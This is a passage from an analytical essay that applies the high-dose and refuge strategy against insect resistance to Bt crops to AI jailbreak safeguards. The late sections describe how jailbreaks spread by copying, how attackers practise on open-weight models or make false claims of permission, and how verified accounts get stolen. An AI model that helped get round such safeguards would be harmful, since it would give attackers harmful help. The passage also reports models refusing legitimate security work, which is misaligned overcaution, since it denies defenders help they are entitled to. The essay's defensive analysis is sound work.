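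That is hard to verify because estimates of dominance depend on the dose, and laboratory results may not hold in the field, where the amount of toxin in a plant changes over the season. Gould also notes that even a crop that meets the official standard would fail if a resistance gene let rs insects tolerate more than 25 times the normal lethal dose.

When resistance is fully dominant, a larger refuge helps only a little. In the one-gene model, raising the refuge from 20% to 50% lengthens the delay from six generations to 12. Tabashnik also concludes in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* that refuges can delay resistance even when the dose is not high. For an African stem borer with dominant resistance, Campagne and colleagues calculate a delay of 11 to 16 generations, close to their estimate of about 14 from field data.

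Ringland and George warn that an ordinary refuge may even speed up resistance in such cases. The refuge weakens selection but also keeps more pests alive, so the population falls less before resistant insects take over. They propose enclosing the refuge in a screen with small gaps, which would protect the susceptible insects inside and let a few out to mate. In their model, a screened refuge on 1% of the land kept resistance low indefinitely, even though 40% of rs insects and 30% of ss insects survived on the crop. The result is theoretical and depends on the insects outside the screen mixing thoroughly.

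### Why a middling dose can be the worst

Whether resistance is dominant depends on the dose as well as the gene. Georghiou and Taylor show this with mosquito larvae exposed to the insecticide permethrin. At a small dose, larvae with one copy of the resistance gene (rs) survived, so resistance was effectively dominant. A larger dose killed them, so the same gene was effectively recessive.

Three made-up doses show the consequence, again with a 20% refuge, which is included in the survival figures. A weak dose kills 10% of ss insects and 5% of rs insects on the crop. Overall, 92% of ss insects and 96% of rs insects survive, so a rare resistance gene becomes about 4% more common each generation. A middling dose kills 95% of ss insects but only half of the rs insects. Overall survival is 24% for ss insects and 60% for rs insects, so the gene becomes 2.5 times as common each generation. A high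 dose kills all ss insects and 99% of rs insects on the crop. Overall survival is 20% and 20.8%, and the gene again becomes about 4% more common each generation. The weak dose delays resistance about as well as the high one but barely protects the crop. The middling dose protects the crop at first but gives rs insects a large advantage.

EPA's *Background for Insect Resistance Management Questions* (2000) reports simulations by Gould of how strongly the dose affects the value of a refuge. The simulations assume random mating and three generations a year, and measure how long a resistance gene takes to rise in frequency from 0.1% to 50%.

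| rs survival on the crop | ss survival on the crop | Years with a 4% refuge | Years with a 20% refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 12 | 62.3 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 5.3 | 22.7 |
| 20% | 10% | 4 | 7.7 |

Enlarging the refuge from 4% to 20% adds about 50 years at the highest dose but less than four at the moderate one. The first two crops both kill 99.99% of ss insects, so they would look equally effective to a farmer, but with the larger refuge one lasts almost three times as long as the other.

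Sprays seldom reach the doses at which adding more toxin delays resistance. Regulators set the maximum dose on a label at about the minimum that controls the pest, to limit harm to other species. *Identifying circumstances under which high insecticide dose increases or decreases resistance selection* (Helps, Paveley and van den Bosch, 2017) cites a typical aim of 80–90% control in 80–90% of field trials. In the paper's simulations, lowering the dose of a spray often slowed resistance. A lower dose could speed resistance up only when the spray was highly effective, the resistance gene was recessive and many less resistant insects were arriving from outside.

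Bt plants can produce much more toxin than a spray delivers, but the dose can fall from high to moderate without the farmer noticing. In Australia, researchers found that environmental conditions could greatly reduce the amount of toxin in Bt cotton.

### When resistance genes are already common

Even fully recessive resistance spreads quickly if it starts at a higher frequency. In the one-gene model with a 20% refuge and no rs survival, the delay is 258 generations at a starting frequency of 0.1%, 30 at 1%, and five at 10%.

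Regulators therefore needed evidence that resistance genes were rare, but recessive genes are hard to find. If one copy in a thousand is resistant, a researcher would have to test about a million larvae to expect a single rr insect. Researchers can search more efficiently by breeding families from wild-caught females and mating brothers with sisters, so that some grandchildren inherit two copies of any hidden resistance gene. Tests of this kind on European corn borers, a major maize pest, put the frequency in the United States below 0.124% with 95% certainty. The EPA took this as support for its assumption of less than 0.1%, although the upper limit was slightly higher.

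Resistance genes have to be rare for each toxin separately. Sappington (2024) writes in *Critical Facets of European Corn Borer Adult Movement Ecology* that, before selection, genes for resistance to the Bt protein Cry1Ab were very rare in the European corn borer, but genes for resistance to another Bt protein, Cry1Fa, were not.

### When resistant insects mate with each other

Random mating keeps rr insects rare. Suppose instead that 5% of matings pair insects of the same type and the rest are random. At a gene frequency of one in a thousand, about 51 offspring in a million are rr, compared with one in a million under fully random mating, and all of them can survive on the crop. The effect is similar to that of 5% of rs insects surviving, and the two effects add together. Campagne and colleagues calculate that with a 20% refuge, a resistance gene takes about 2,500 generations to rise from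 0.01% to 10% if resistance is fully recessive and mating is fully random. With 2.5% dominance and 2.5% non-random mating, it takes about 30 generations.

Deviations this small are hard to detect because most genetic studies of pest moths could pick up non-random mating only above about 10%. Non-random mating could occur because some resistant larvae grow more slowly on the crop, so they become adults late and meet mainly other late developers. Moths may also mate before leaving the field where they grew up. Studies of the European corn borer found mating within about 50 metres, equivalent to perhaps 5% non-random mating. Sappington reviews later evidence that a large percentage of adults migrate from their home field, mostly before mating, which would make mating more random.

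*Evolution of resistance to Bt crops* (Ives and Andow, 2002) found in simulations of the corn borer that reducing moth movement made control last about 100 times longer before failing, while less than doubling the number of pests. Resistant moths mated with each other somewhat more often, but two other effects outweighed this. Fewer susceptible females left the refuge to lay eggs on toxic plants, where their offspring would die. Resistant males in the Bt fields also had few females to mate with and many susceptible rivals arriving from the refuge.

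The two studies differ because Campagne and colleagues change only the mating pattern, in a landscape where toxic and toxin-free plants are thoroughly mixed. In Ives and Andow's model, limited movement makes mating less random but also protects susceptible insects. How far apart to plant the refuge and the crop therefore depends on how the pest species moves.

### Seed mixes and moving larvae

Seed companies can mix toxin-free seed into the bag, scattering the refuge through the field. Farmers then can't skip planting the refuge, and resistant and susceptible adults grow up side by side. But larvae of some species crawl from plant to plant. Gould describes an rs larva that feeds on a toxic plant just long enough to take in an intermediate dose and then moves to a toxin-free one. This raises its chance of survival, and so raises h in the model, even though the plants make just as much toxin.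 Susceptible larvae that crawl from toxin-free plants to toxic ones die, which shrinks the effective refuge.

Separate blocks avoid this problem, but Rausher points out in *Co-evolution and plant resistance to natural enemies* that they can be too far apart for adults that don't travel before mating. Colorado potato beetle larvae and adults walk between plants as they feed, and the adults often move only short distances before mating, so specialists advised planting blocks of ordinary potatoes inside Bt fields or along their edges.

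Modellers disagree about whether seed mixes or separate blocks delay resistance longer, and some find that mixes do at least as well. For Bt maize aimed at the European corn borer, early rules required a separate refuge of at least 20% within 0.8 kilometres. Regulators now allow seed mixes with 5% refuge seed for maize with several toxins. Sappington considers such mixes problematic for a moth that leaves its home field before mating.

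### Pests that do not mate

The argument does not apply to pests that reproduce without mating. The peach-potato aphid reproduces this way in Britain, and Helps and colleagues point out that a resistant female produces more resistant offspring. Because she does not mate with susceptible insects, her two resistance copies are not split up, and there is no vulnerable rs generation for a high dose to kill.

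A refuge would still weaken selection among such aphids. If susceptible aphids survived only in the refuge and resistant ones survived everywhere, a rare resistant type would multiply by 1/ρ each generation relative to the rest. With a 20% refuge, that is a fivefold increase, the same as for fully dominant resistance in a pest that mates. A 50% refuge would reduce it to twofold. Growers would therefore have to leave much more of the crop unprotected to delay resistance by a few generations.

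## What happened to Bt crops in the field

Farmers have grown Bt crops since 1996, long enough to compare the theory of high doses and refuges with what happened to the pests. The results range from the eradication of one moth to the withdrawal of one type of maize after four years. Whether the strategy is a good model for AI safeguards depends partly on whether it worked on farms and how much high doses and refuges each contributed.

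### The global record

Researchers monitor resistance mainly by feeding insects collected from the field a concentration of toxin that kills nearly all susceptible insects and counting the survivors. A case counts as practical resistance if more than half of a population is resistant and the crop protects less well. It counts as an early warning if the insects have become significantly less susceptible for genetic reasons but nobody has reported weaker protection.

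*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) sorts 73 cases this way, covering 24 pest species and the first 25 years of Bt crops. Each case is the response of one pest species in one country to one Bt toxin. By 2020, 26 cases had reached practical resistance, up from three in 2005. Another 17 were early warnings, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. In August 2024, Tabashnik updated the count to 30 cases of practical resistance out of 80, involving 11 species in seven countries.

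These totals depend on how resistance is defined. Practical resistance means only that some populations are resistant, so the same crop may still work elsewhere in the country. *Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bacillus thuringiensis Toxins* (Afzal, Ijaz and colleagues, 2024) instead graded resistance in moths by how much more toxin it took to kill half of a field sample than half of a susceptible strain. By that measure, pink bollworms in India had at most moderate resistance to the toxin Cry1Ac, at 47 times the dose for a susceptible strain, yet Bt cotton was soon failing to control them.

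In 1997, modellers predicted that pests could become resistant in as few as three years. *Surge in insect resistance to transgenic crops* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2017) examined the 16 cases of practical resistance known by then. Resistance first appeared in field samples an average of 5.2 years after farmers in the region began planting the crop, with a range of zero to ten years. In 17 other cases, the pest had lost no susceptibility after an average of 10.6 years. The forecast was right that resistance could develop that quickly, since a few pests needed two years or less, but it was too pessimistic as a general expectation. Nogueira Alves and colleagues' judgement that insecticidal crops work only for a short time also fits some pests and not others.

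Much of the rise in cases reflects the growth in the area planted with Bt crops, from 1.1 million hectares in 1996 to 98.5 million in 2016. The number of new cases per 10 million hectares of average planted area was about the same in both decades, at 2.3 in the first and 2.0 in the second. But newer crops tended to fail sooner after their introduction, partly because resistance to an older toxin also protected pests against a similar new one. Researchers published their results an average of 3.4 years after collecting the resistant insects, so the counts lag behind events.

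Some successes have since ended. Bt maize controlled the European corn borer in North America for more than two decades before researchers found resistance to the toxin Cry1Fa in Nova Scotia in 2018. Sappington noted that genes for resistance to Cry1Fa were never very rare in this species, which may be why that toxin failed first. *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer* reports the first resistance to two more toxins, Cry1Ab and Cry1A.105, from Canadian test plots monitored between 2019 and 2023. University of Minnesota Extension's *Detection of European corn borer damage* (2026) reports confirmed damage in Connecticut between 2023 and 2025 to maize containing Cry1Ab, Cry1A.105 and Cry2Ab2.

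### Pink bollworm in three countries

The pink bollworm is a moth whose caterpillars feed inside cotton bolls, where sprays hardly reach them. It eats little besides cotton, so the share of cotton without Bt is a fair measure of its refuge. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares what happened in the United States, China and India, the three largest cotton producers.

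The moth remained susceptible to Bt cotton in Arizona from 1996 to 2005, even though resistance seemed likely to develop quickly there. The moth has five generations a year in the state, Bt varieties have covered more than half of the cotton since 1997, and researchers had already bred resistant strains in the laboratory. But most growers planted the required refuges during those years, and non-Bt cotton made up more than a quarter of the state's cotton every year.

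In 2006 the EPA allowed Arizona growers to stop planting refuges as part of a programme to eradicate the moth. By 2014 the programme had released 11.4 billion sterile moths in the state. A refuge supplies susceptible mates for resistant moths, but it also breeds more pests. Sterile moths can replace those mates because a resistant moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring. Bt cotton kept the wild population small, which made it easier for the sterile moths to outnumber it. Non-Bt fields, where more wild moths could survive, received ten times as many sterile moths per hectare as Bt fields.

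Between 2010 and 2018, inspectors found no pink bollworm larvae in 86,413 bolls of non-Bt cotton, and in 2018 the US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States. Insecticide use on cotton fell by 82%. Sterile moths alone would probably not have achieved this. According to *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique*, California had released them since 1968, which kept the pest out of the San Joaquin Valley, but the American cotton industry was still losing about $32 million a year to it when the larger programme began.

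China did not require refuges of non-Bt cotton. Its policy relied on other crops to feed susceptible cotton bollworms, the main target of Bt cotton, but pink bollworms there feed almost entirely on cotton. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*, tracked pink bollworms in the Yangtze River Valley, where the Bt share of cotton rose from 9% in 2000 to 94% in 2009. At a dose that kills nearly all susceptible larvae, none of the 24 populations tested from 2005 to 2007 had survivors, but 15 of the 27 tested from 2008 to 2010 did. Weaker toxin probably doesn't explain the increase, because a susceptible laboratory strain tested every year showed no significant change. Resistance was still slight, with a median survival of 1.6%, and nobody had reported a failure of Bt cotton.

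Over the next five years, resistance fell. *Recent progress on the interaction between insects and Bacillus thuringiensis crops* attributes this mainly to a change in seed. Companies make hybrid seed by crossing Bt cotton with ordinary cotton by hand, which is expensive. Letting the hybrids pollinate themselves produces cheaper second-generation seed. Because each hybrid has only one copy of the Bt gene, a quarter of the second generation inherits none, so a field sown with this seed contains a 25% refuge scattered among the Bt plants. Tabashnik and Carrière (2019), in *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm*, write that farmers adopted this refuge unknowingly, apparently because the seed seemed more profitable in the short term.

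A refuge alone can slow the spread of a resistance gene but cannot make the gene rarer. For that, the gene must also carry a fitness cost, meaning that resistant insects do worse than susceptible ones where there is no toxin. In the simulations Fabrick and colleagues describe, the larger refuge, fitness costs and incomplete resistance were together enough to explain the decline. The moths were still susceptible in 2017, the last year of monitoring the paper reports.

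India approved Bt cotton in 2002, after farmers in the west had reportedly grown it illegally for several years. The government required a refuge of at least 20%, but most farmers seem to have ignored the rule. Researchers first found resistance in pink bollworms collected in Gujarat in 2008, and by 2010 they had found it in two neighbouring states. Cotton with a second toxin, Cry2Ab, went on sale in 2006, and by 2015 pink bollworms in many areas were resistant to both toxins. Bt varieties still made up 94% of Indian cotton in 2019, perhaps because other seed was hard to find and Bt cotton still controlled a different pest, the cotton bollworm.

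The contrast suggests that refuges delayed resistance, but nobody assigned the policies at random, and the two countries with too few refuges, China and India, also lacked a high dose. In Arizona, Bt cotton killed virtually all susceptible pink bollworms. Wan and colleagues cite field trials of the most common variety in China, on which an average of 1.3% of larvae survived in August and 11% in October, as the toxin level changed over the season. Many susceptible larvae also survived on Indian varieties.

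Fabrick and colleagues conclude that management, not a genetic limit, caused the different outcomes. Genetics could have mattered because the pink bollworm may come from South Asia, so Indian populations could have had a greater variety of resistance genes than those that had recently invaded America and China. But when they compared resistant strains bred in American and Chinese laboratories with resistant moths from Indian fields, they found that resistance to each toxin involved mutations in the same gene in all three countries.

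Their comparison shows that American and Chinese moths could evolve the same kind of resistance, but it doesn't show that resistance genes were equally common everywhere when planting began. Wan and colleagues note that the initial frequency in Arizona was relatively high, so the outcome there is less likely to be due to resistance genes happening to be rare at the start.

The change over time within China is stronger evidence for refuges, because the pest and the region stayed the same. Resistance appeared two years after Bt varieties came to make up more than 80% of the valley's cotton, and it declined after the hybrid seed restored a refuge. This was not a controlled test, though, because farmers changed their seed as well as the size of the refuge.

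### Failures in Africa and the Americas

*Busseola fusca*, an African stem borer, became resistant to Bt maize in South Africa after eight years. To find out how it inherits resistance, Campagne, Kruger and colleagues crossed resistant moths from South African farms with susceptible ones from Kenya and reared the offspring on cut maize stems (*Dominant Inheritance of Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Corn in Busseola fusca*, 2013).

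| Parents | Survival on Bt maize | Survival on ordinary maize |
|---|---|---|
| Both susceptible | 0% of 120 | 24% of 120 |
| One resistant, one susceptible | 38% of 60 | 13% of 30 |
| Both resistant | 25% of 195 | 26% of 183 |

Larvae with one resistant parent survived at least as well as those with two, so resistance was dominant. The exact degree of dominance is uncertain, because only two of the 11 mixed pairs produced enough eggs and the two strains came from different countries. Field data from before the maize went on sale had already shown that it did not deliver a high dose to this pest. A higher dose might still not have killed larvae with a single copy of the resistance gene.

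The high-dose condition was not met for the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae attack maize roots. Resistance to the toxin Cry3Bb also appears to have protected the beetles against two closely related toxins. Researchers found resistance to one of these, eCry3.1Ab, in the field before maize containing it was on sale, which is why the range of times to resistance starts at zero. Seed companies have since combined Bt with RNA interference, which suppresses a gene the insect needs to survive. Seed World's *Field Data Show Rootworm Resistance Erodes Bt + RNAi Protection* (2025) describes a study of field data from several states, in which the combination protected maize less well where the beetles were already resistant to Bt.

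In Puerto Rico, the fall armyworm became resistant to maize containing Cry1F after four years, and the maize was taken off the market there. In tests, its resistance ranged from partly to highly recessive, so this failure differs from the one in South Africa. Recessive resistance can still spread quickly if refuges are scarce. In the one-gene model, cutting the refuge from 20% to 1% shortens the delay before resistance from 258 generations to 15 if the resistance gene is rare and fully recessive. It is unclear from the evidence whether scarce refuges, an initially common gene or an inadequate dose mattered most in Puerto Rico.

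In Brazil, the armyworm became resistant to each of two Bt toxins about two years after farmers began growing maize that contained it. The armyworm also eats cotton and soybeans, and Brazilian farmers have planted Bt versions of both. Other crops give a pest little refuge if they contain Bt too.

### Natural refuges in northern China

Asia's cotton bollworm, *Helicoverpa armigera*, eats maize, peanuts, soybeans and many other plants. In northern China, cotton is its only host plant that contains Bt, so the others can act as refuges. In *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023) used 15 years of monitoring to test whether such refuges can slow resistance that is neither rare nor recessive. They analysed 140,362 insects from 25 sites in six provinces, using feeding tests and DNA tests for one resistance mutation.

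A single copy of the mutation gives most of the protection that two copies give (h = 0.79). The mutation's frequency rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016. It was still 10% in 2020, although a largely dominant mutation at that frequency should have spread fast. The share of larvae that survived the feeding test rose from 0.9% in 2010 to 7.6% in 2016. It was 9.3% in 2020, not a significant increase.

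The bollworm's refuge had grown in the meantime. Farmers planted 78% less cotton in 2019 than in 2010, because labour costs had risen, cotton prices had fallen and government policy favoured maize. Guan and colleagues weighted each crop by the number of bollworms it produces, and estimated that the refuge grew from an average of 66% before 2016 to 85% afterwards.

They then simulated the mutation's spread from its 2006 frequency under three assumptions. With refuges assumed to have no effect, the mutation's frequency passed 75% by 2007. With only non-Bt cotton counted as a refuge, it did so by 2009. With all non-Bt host plants counted, it reached 13% in 2020, close to the observed 10%.

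A fitness cost may explain why the mutation stopped spreading. This cost affects only insects with two copies of the mutation. With random mating, one in a thousand copies is in such an insect when the mutation's frequency is 0.1%, and one in ten when it is 10%. As the mutation becomes more common, selection against it therefore grows stronger, until it can balance the advantage that resistant insects have on the shrinking area of Bt cotton.

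Guan and colleagues also checked whether changes in spraying could explain the result. Fewer sprays on other crops would have let more susceptible moths survive, and more sprays on cotton would have killed more resistant ones. Instead, spraying against the bollworm had increased on other crops and decreased on cotton. This makes it more plausible that refuges caused the result, although the study had no comparison region where refuges stayed small, and Guan and colleagues say they cannot exclude factors they did not examine.

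Resistance could also start rising again. Among resistant insects, the mutation's frequency grew from 40% in 2016 to 50% in 2020, and planting Bt maize in the region would remove much of the refuge. The larger refuge also had a drawback, since a separate study of three of the six provinces linked the decline of Bt cotton to more moths, greater crop losses and more spraying on other crops.

Natural refuges have not always been enough. Australian bollworms also had other crops to feed on, but *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* notes that they rapidly became resistant to the synthetic insecticides farmers sprayed on cotton. By contrast, *Managing Practical Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bt Cotton in China* (Quan and Wu, 2023) reports no failures of Bt cotton in China in 25 years. *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt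 crops* therefore treats both Chinese bollworm cases mainly as warnings.

### Whether refuges or dose did more

The broadest test of the high dose comes from the 2017 review by Tabashnik and Carrière, who could judge the dose in 30 cases. The crop met the high-dose standard in nine of the 13 cases in which the pest remained susceptible, and in none of the 17 with practical resistance or an early warning of it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.0001). Both groups of pests averaged about four generations a year, so faster breeding does not explain the resistance.

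However, the 30 cases are less independent than that calculation assumes. The 16 cases of practical resistance known at the time came from only seven species, some of which were resistant to several similar toxins. In two of the four cases in which a pest remained susceptible without a high dose, the pest also had little exposure to the toxin. One of these was the European corn borer on Cry1F maize in the United States. The resistance found in Nova Scotia a year later was to the same toxin.

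Two American moths that attack cotton and can feed on many other plants offer a closer comparison. Bt cotton delivers a high dose to the tobacco budworm, which has remained susceptible, but not to the American cotton bollworm, which has become resistant. The bollworm was also exposed to similar toxins in Bt maize, so the dose in cotton may not fully explain the difference.

The one-gene model shows roughly how the two parts combine. A 25% refuge is close to Arizona's before 2006, and a 6% refuge is the same as the Yangtze Valley's in 2009. The table shows how many generations a resistance gene takes to rise from 0.1% to more than 50%.

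| Refuge | No rs insects survive on the crop | 5% of rs insects survive on the crop |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 340 | 32 |
| 6% | about 70 | 9 |

At either refuge size, letting 5% of rs insects survive shortens the delay more than cutting the refuge from 25% to 6% does. Both changes together cut the delay from about 340 generations to nine, or from 68 years to less than two for a moth with five generations a year. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but they show why a comparison between Arizona and India doesn't establish that refuges alone delayed resistance.

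Refuges have also delayed resistance without a high dose, but only when they were very large. Australian growers of cotton with one toxin had to plant at least 70% non-Bt cotton, and resistance was still rare when they switched to cotton with two toxins in 2004. In northern China, the mutation became a hundred times more common while the refuge averaged 66%, and it stopped spreading only when the refuge reached about 85%. A refuge may therefore have to include most of the plants the pest eats to make up for a weak dose.

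## Whether AI safeguards can have a high dose or a refuge

In northern China a very large refuge held back resistance even though a single copy of the resistance gene gave insects most of the protection. AI companies may not be able to slow jailbreaks in the same way, by leaving some systems or requests lightly protected, because refuges get much of their effect from the way insects mate, and jailbreaks spread by copying.

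### Copying instead of mating

When a rare rr moth mates with a moth from a refuge, all their offspring are rs, and a high dose kills those that hatch on the crop. Jailbreaks have no such vulnerable generation, because a person who copies one gets all of it, and so does anyone who copies from that person.

Suppose that 1,000 people want harmful help and one of them has a jailbreak that always works. Of the 1,000, 80% use a system that blocks every harmful request made without the jailbreak, and 20% use unprotected systems, which act as a refuge. The person with the jailbreak succeeds, and so do about 200 others. If 1,000 newcomers each copy the method of a randomly chosen person who succeeded, about five of them use the jailbreak. The ratio of people who use it to people who don't has grown fivefold, and it grows fivefold again in every later round. With a 50% refuge, the ratio only doubles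 each round.

| Rounds of copying | Share using the jailbreak, 20% refuge | Share using the jailbreak, 50% refuge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 38% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 76% | 3.1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 51% |

With the smaller refuge, the jailbreak passes 50% between the fourth and fifth rounds. Leaving half of all use unprotected delays this only until the tenth round. In the one-gene model, a fully recessive resistance gene that started at the same frequency took 258 generations to pass 50% with a 20% refuge.

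*Comparing the refuge strategy for managing the evolution of insect resistance* (Crowder and Carrière, 2009) made the same comparison for insects. It simulated pests that mate and pests that reproduce without mating, such as many aphids. At the start, one gene copy in a thousand was the resistant version, and the study counted the generations until half the insects were resistant.

| Refuge | Mating pests, recessive resistance | Non-mating pests, recessive resistance | Non-mating pests, dominant resistance |
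|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 118 | 6 | 3 |
| 30% | 438 | 12 | 6 |
| 50% | over 1,000 | 20 | 9 |

The two columns for non-mating pests differ only because they start with different shares of resistant insects. The simulation starts with one resistant insect in a million if resistance is recessive, because only rr insects are then resistant, and with about two in a thousand if it is dominant. A jailbreak that one person in a thousand knows is much closer to the dominant case.

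Crowder and Carrière found that a refuge could greatly delay resistance in non-mating pests only if resistant insects did worse than susceptible ones in the refuge and also did worse on the toxic crop than off it. In the copying example, the second condition would mean a jailbreak that often fails on the protected system. If it works there on one attempt in ten, its users succeed 28% of the time overall, compared with 20% for everyone else, and it takes about 21 rounds to reach half of users instead of four or five. But people, unlike insects, can try again. Ten attempts each would raise the jailbreak's success rate on the protected system to 65% and cut the time to between five and six rounds.

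The example also assumes that people drop out when the safeguard blocks them, but in practice they can look for something that works. If a tenth of the people blocked in the first round found the jailbreak on a forum, its share would rise from 0.1% to about 8%, and two rounds later ordinary copying would have raised it above 50%.

Some aphids occasionally mate, and Crowder and Carrière expect resistance to evolve more slowly the more often they do. People also combine jailbreak techniques, but this doesn't dilute a good technique, because they can discard the combinations that fail.

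### Lighter protection for less harmful requests

A refuge could still slow adaptation, because people don't need jailbreaks for questions that the system already answers. Developers already protect some subjects far more lightly than others, which is why the AI Security Institute's red team needed hours to break one model's biological safeguards but only minutes to break its safeguards against other kinds of harm.

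Anthropic has recently moved some computer security work to the lightly protected side. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company now lets that model look for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. Anthropic expected this and other changes to reduce the number of times its security safeguards intervene per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, by about 60%. A programmer checking a company's own code for flaws now has less reason to disguise the request.

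This may not reduce the number of people who develop jailbreaks by much. Anthropic's figure measures how often the safeguards intervene, not how often people try to get round them. The people behind the few accounts that kept refining jailbreaks for months in 2023 may have enjoyed the contest, in which case easier answers would not have stopped them. Some lightly protected requests, such as those for help with fraud, also lead to real harm, which grows as more people get answers.

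Attackers could also practise on easy subjects before trying well-defended ones. The FAR.AI test suggests that this practice has limited value, because methods that still worked on Grok 4.5 in other subjects were evidently not enough to break its biological safeguards.

### Verified access for researchers and defenders

Many professionals have legitimate reasons to ask for the same help as attackers. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Security researchers write attack code to prove that a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders have been facing high refusal rates across the leading models. During 2026 the companies expanded programmes that check who is asking and relax the safeguards for approved users.

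OpenAI announced a pilot in February, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who can use the most sensitive abilities.

By August the programme had become Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the separate safeguards that screen security requests to OpenAI's general models, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each arrangement completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits.

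| Model and access | Advanced security requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests, because the general model's own training still led it to refuse. For the most sensitive work, therefore, only Red offers a real alternative to a jailbreak. Even vetted researchers had complained of persistent refusals from the earlier specialised model. The test included only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with routine work such as reviewing code or analysing malware.

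Thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations now use the programme, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*. Individuals need a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key. OpenAI restricts access more tightly as its models become more capable. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red access to get fewer from Astra. Axios says OpenAI delayed Astra's release after the model reached critical hacking abilities in testing. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval as well as Red access.

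Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted security specialists and life scientists. At its release, Anthropic offered Mythos only to a set of American organisations. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, which covers the company's other models, limits what verification can unlock. Approved users can apply for help with work that has legitimate uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it, but not with activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware.

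Verified access programmes can't weaken selection among attackers as a farm refuge does among pests, because the people they shelter were never attackers. They might still reduce the supply of new jailbreaks, because security researchers and biologists are among the people best able to invent them and, without approved access, have a legitimate reason to try. The benefit depends on how many jailbreaks begin with frustrated professionals, which the companies' figures on access and refusals don't measure.

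Verification also gives a company less reason to accept unverified claims of permission, which worked for most attackers in the Talos logs. The company can also make its public safeguards stricter, since legitimate specialists can use verified access instead. Verified access could therefore complement strict safeguards by reducing the harm they do to honest users, whereas a refuge in farming complements the high dose through mating.

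However, the approved accounts are worth stealing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that criminals can pass identity checks with stolen identities or shell companies. In 2025 Anthropic exempted some manually vetted users from its classifiers and paid outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behaviour.

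Some honest users still lack approved access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts after finding a technical error in its own verification process, and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Researchers without access have as much reason as before to look for a jailbreak.

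### Open-weight models as a refuge

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers, look like the most natural refuge because users can remove the safeguards altogether. The attacker in the Talos logs who switched to an uncensored model did not need to invent a jailbreak for the protected one or pass one on.

An open-weight model will draw attackers away from better models only if it is strong enough to help with an attack, and it then gives them the harmful help that safeguards elsewhere exist to prevent. In a farmer's refuge, by contrast, the damage is limited to the plants set aside for the pests.

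Attackers can also practice on open-weight models. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) points out that they can test methods on these models systematically, with no risk of detection or a ban, before trying the best ones on a protected system. It also reports that researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for $200 while preserving its general abilities. One of its authors co-founded a company that sells AI security, but Davies, who works for the British government, also sees much less progress in protecting models that attackers can alter directly.

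An attacker who practices on a downloaded model resembles the larvae in Gould's example, which crawl between toxic and toxin-free plants. When larvae can move freely between the two, the toxin-free refuge can improve their chances of surviving on the toxic plants. But companies often screen requests with separate classifiers that the attacker can't download, so a method that defeats the model may still fail against the complete system.

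Developers of protected systems can't adjust this refuge either, because nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have copied it. A regulator can require farmers to plant 20% or 50% of their land with non-Bt crops, and change the figure if resistance appears.

### Stricter thresholds and their costs

A high dose is meant to kill rs insects, which have no exact counterpart among jailbreaks. But some jailbreaks work only partly or occasionally, and attackers improve them. The closest equivalent of a high dose is a safeguard with enough margin to stop these imperfect jailbreaks as well.

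Anthropic built such a margin into Claude Fable 5, which it released with almost all biology questions blocked. The classifier deliberately covered some content that was very likely harmless, and the system passed flagged questions to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic refined the classifier. Starting strict also matches the advice to farmers to use a high dose from the first planting, while resistance genes are still rare. A company that strengthens its safeguards in small steps may give attackers a series of manageable problems.

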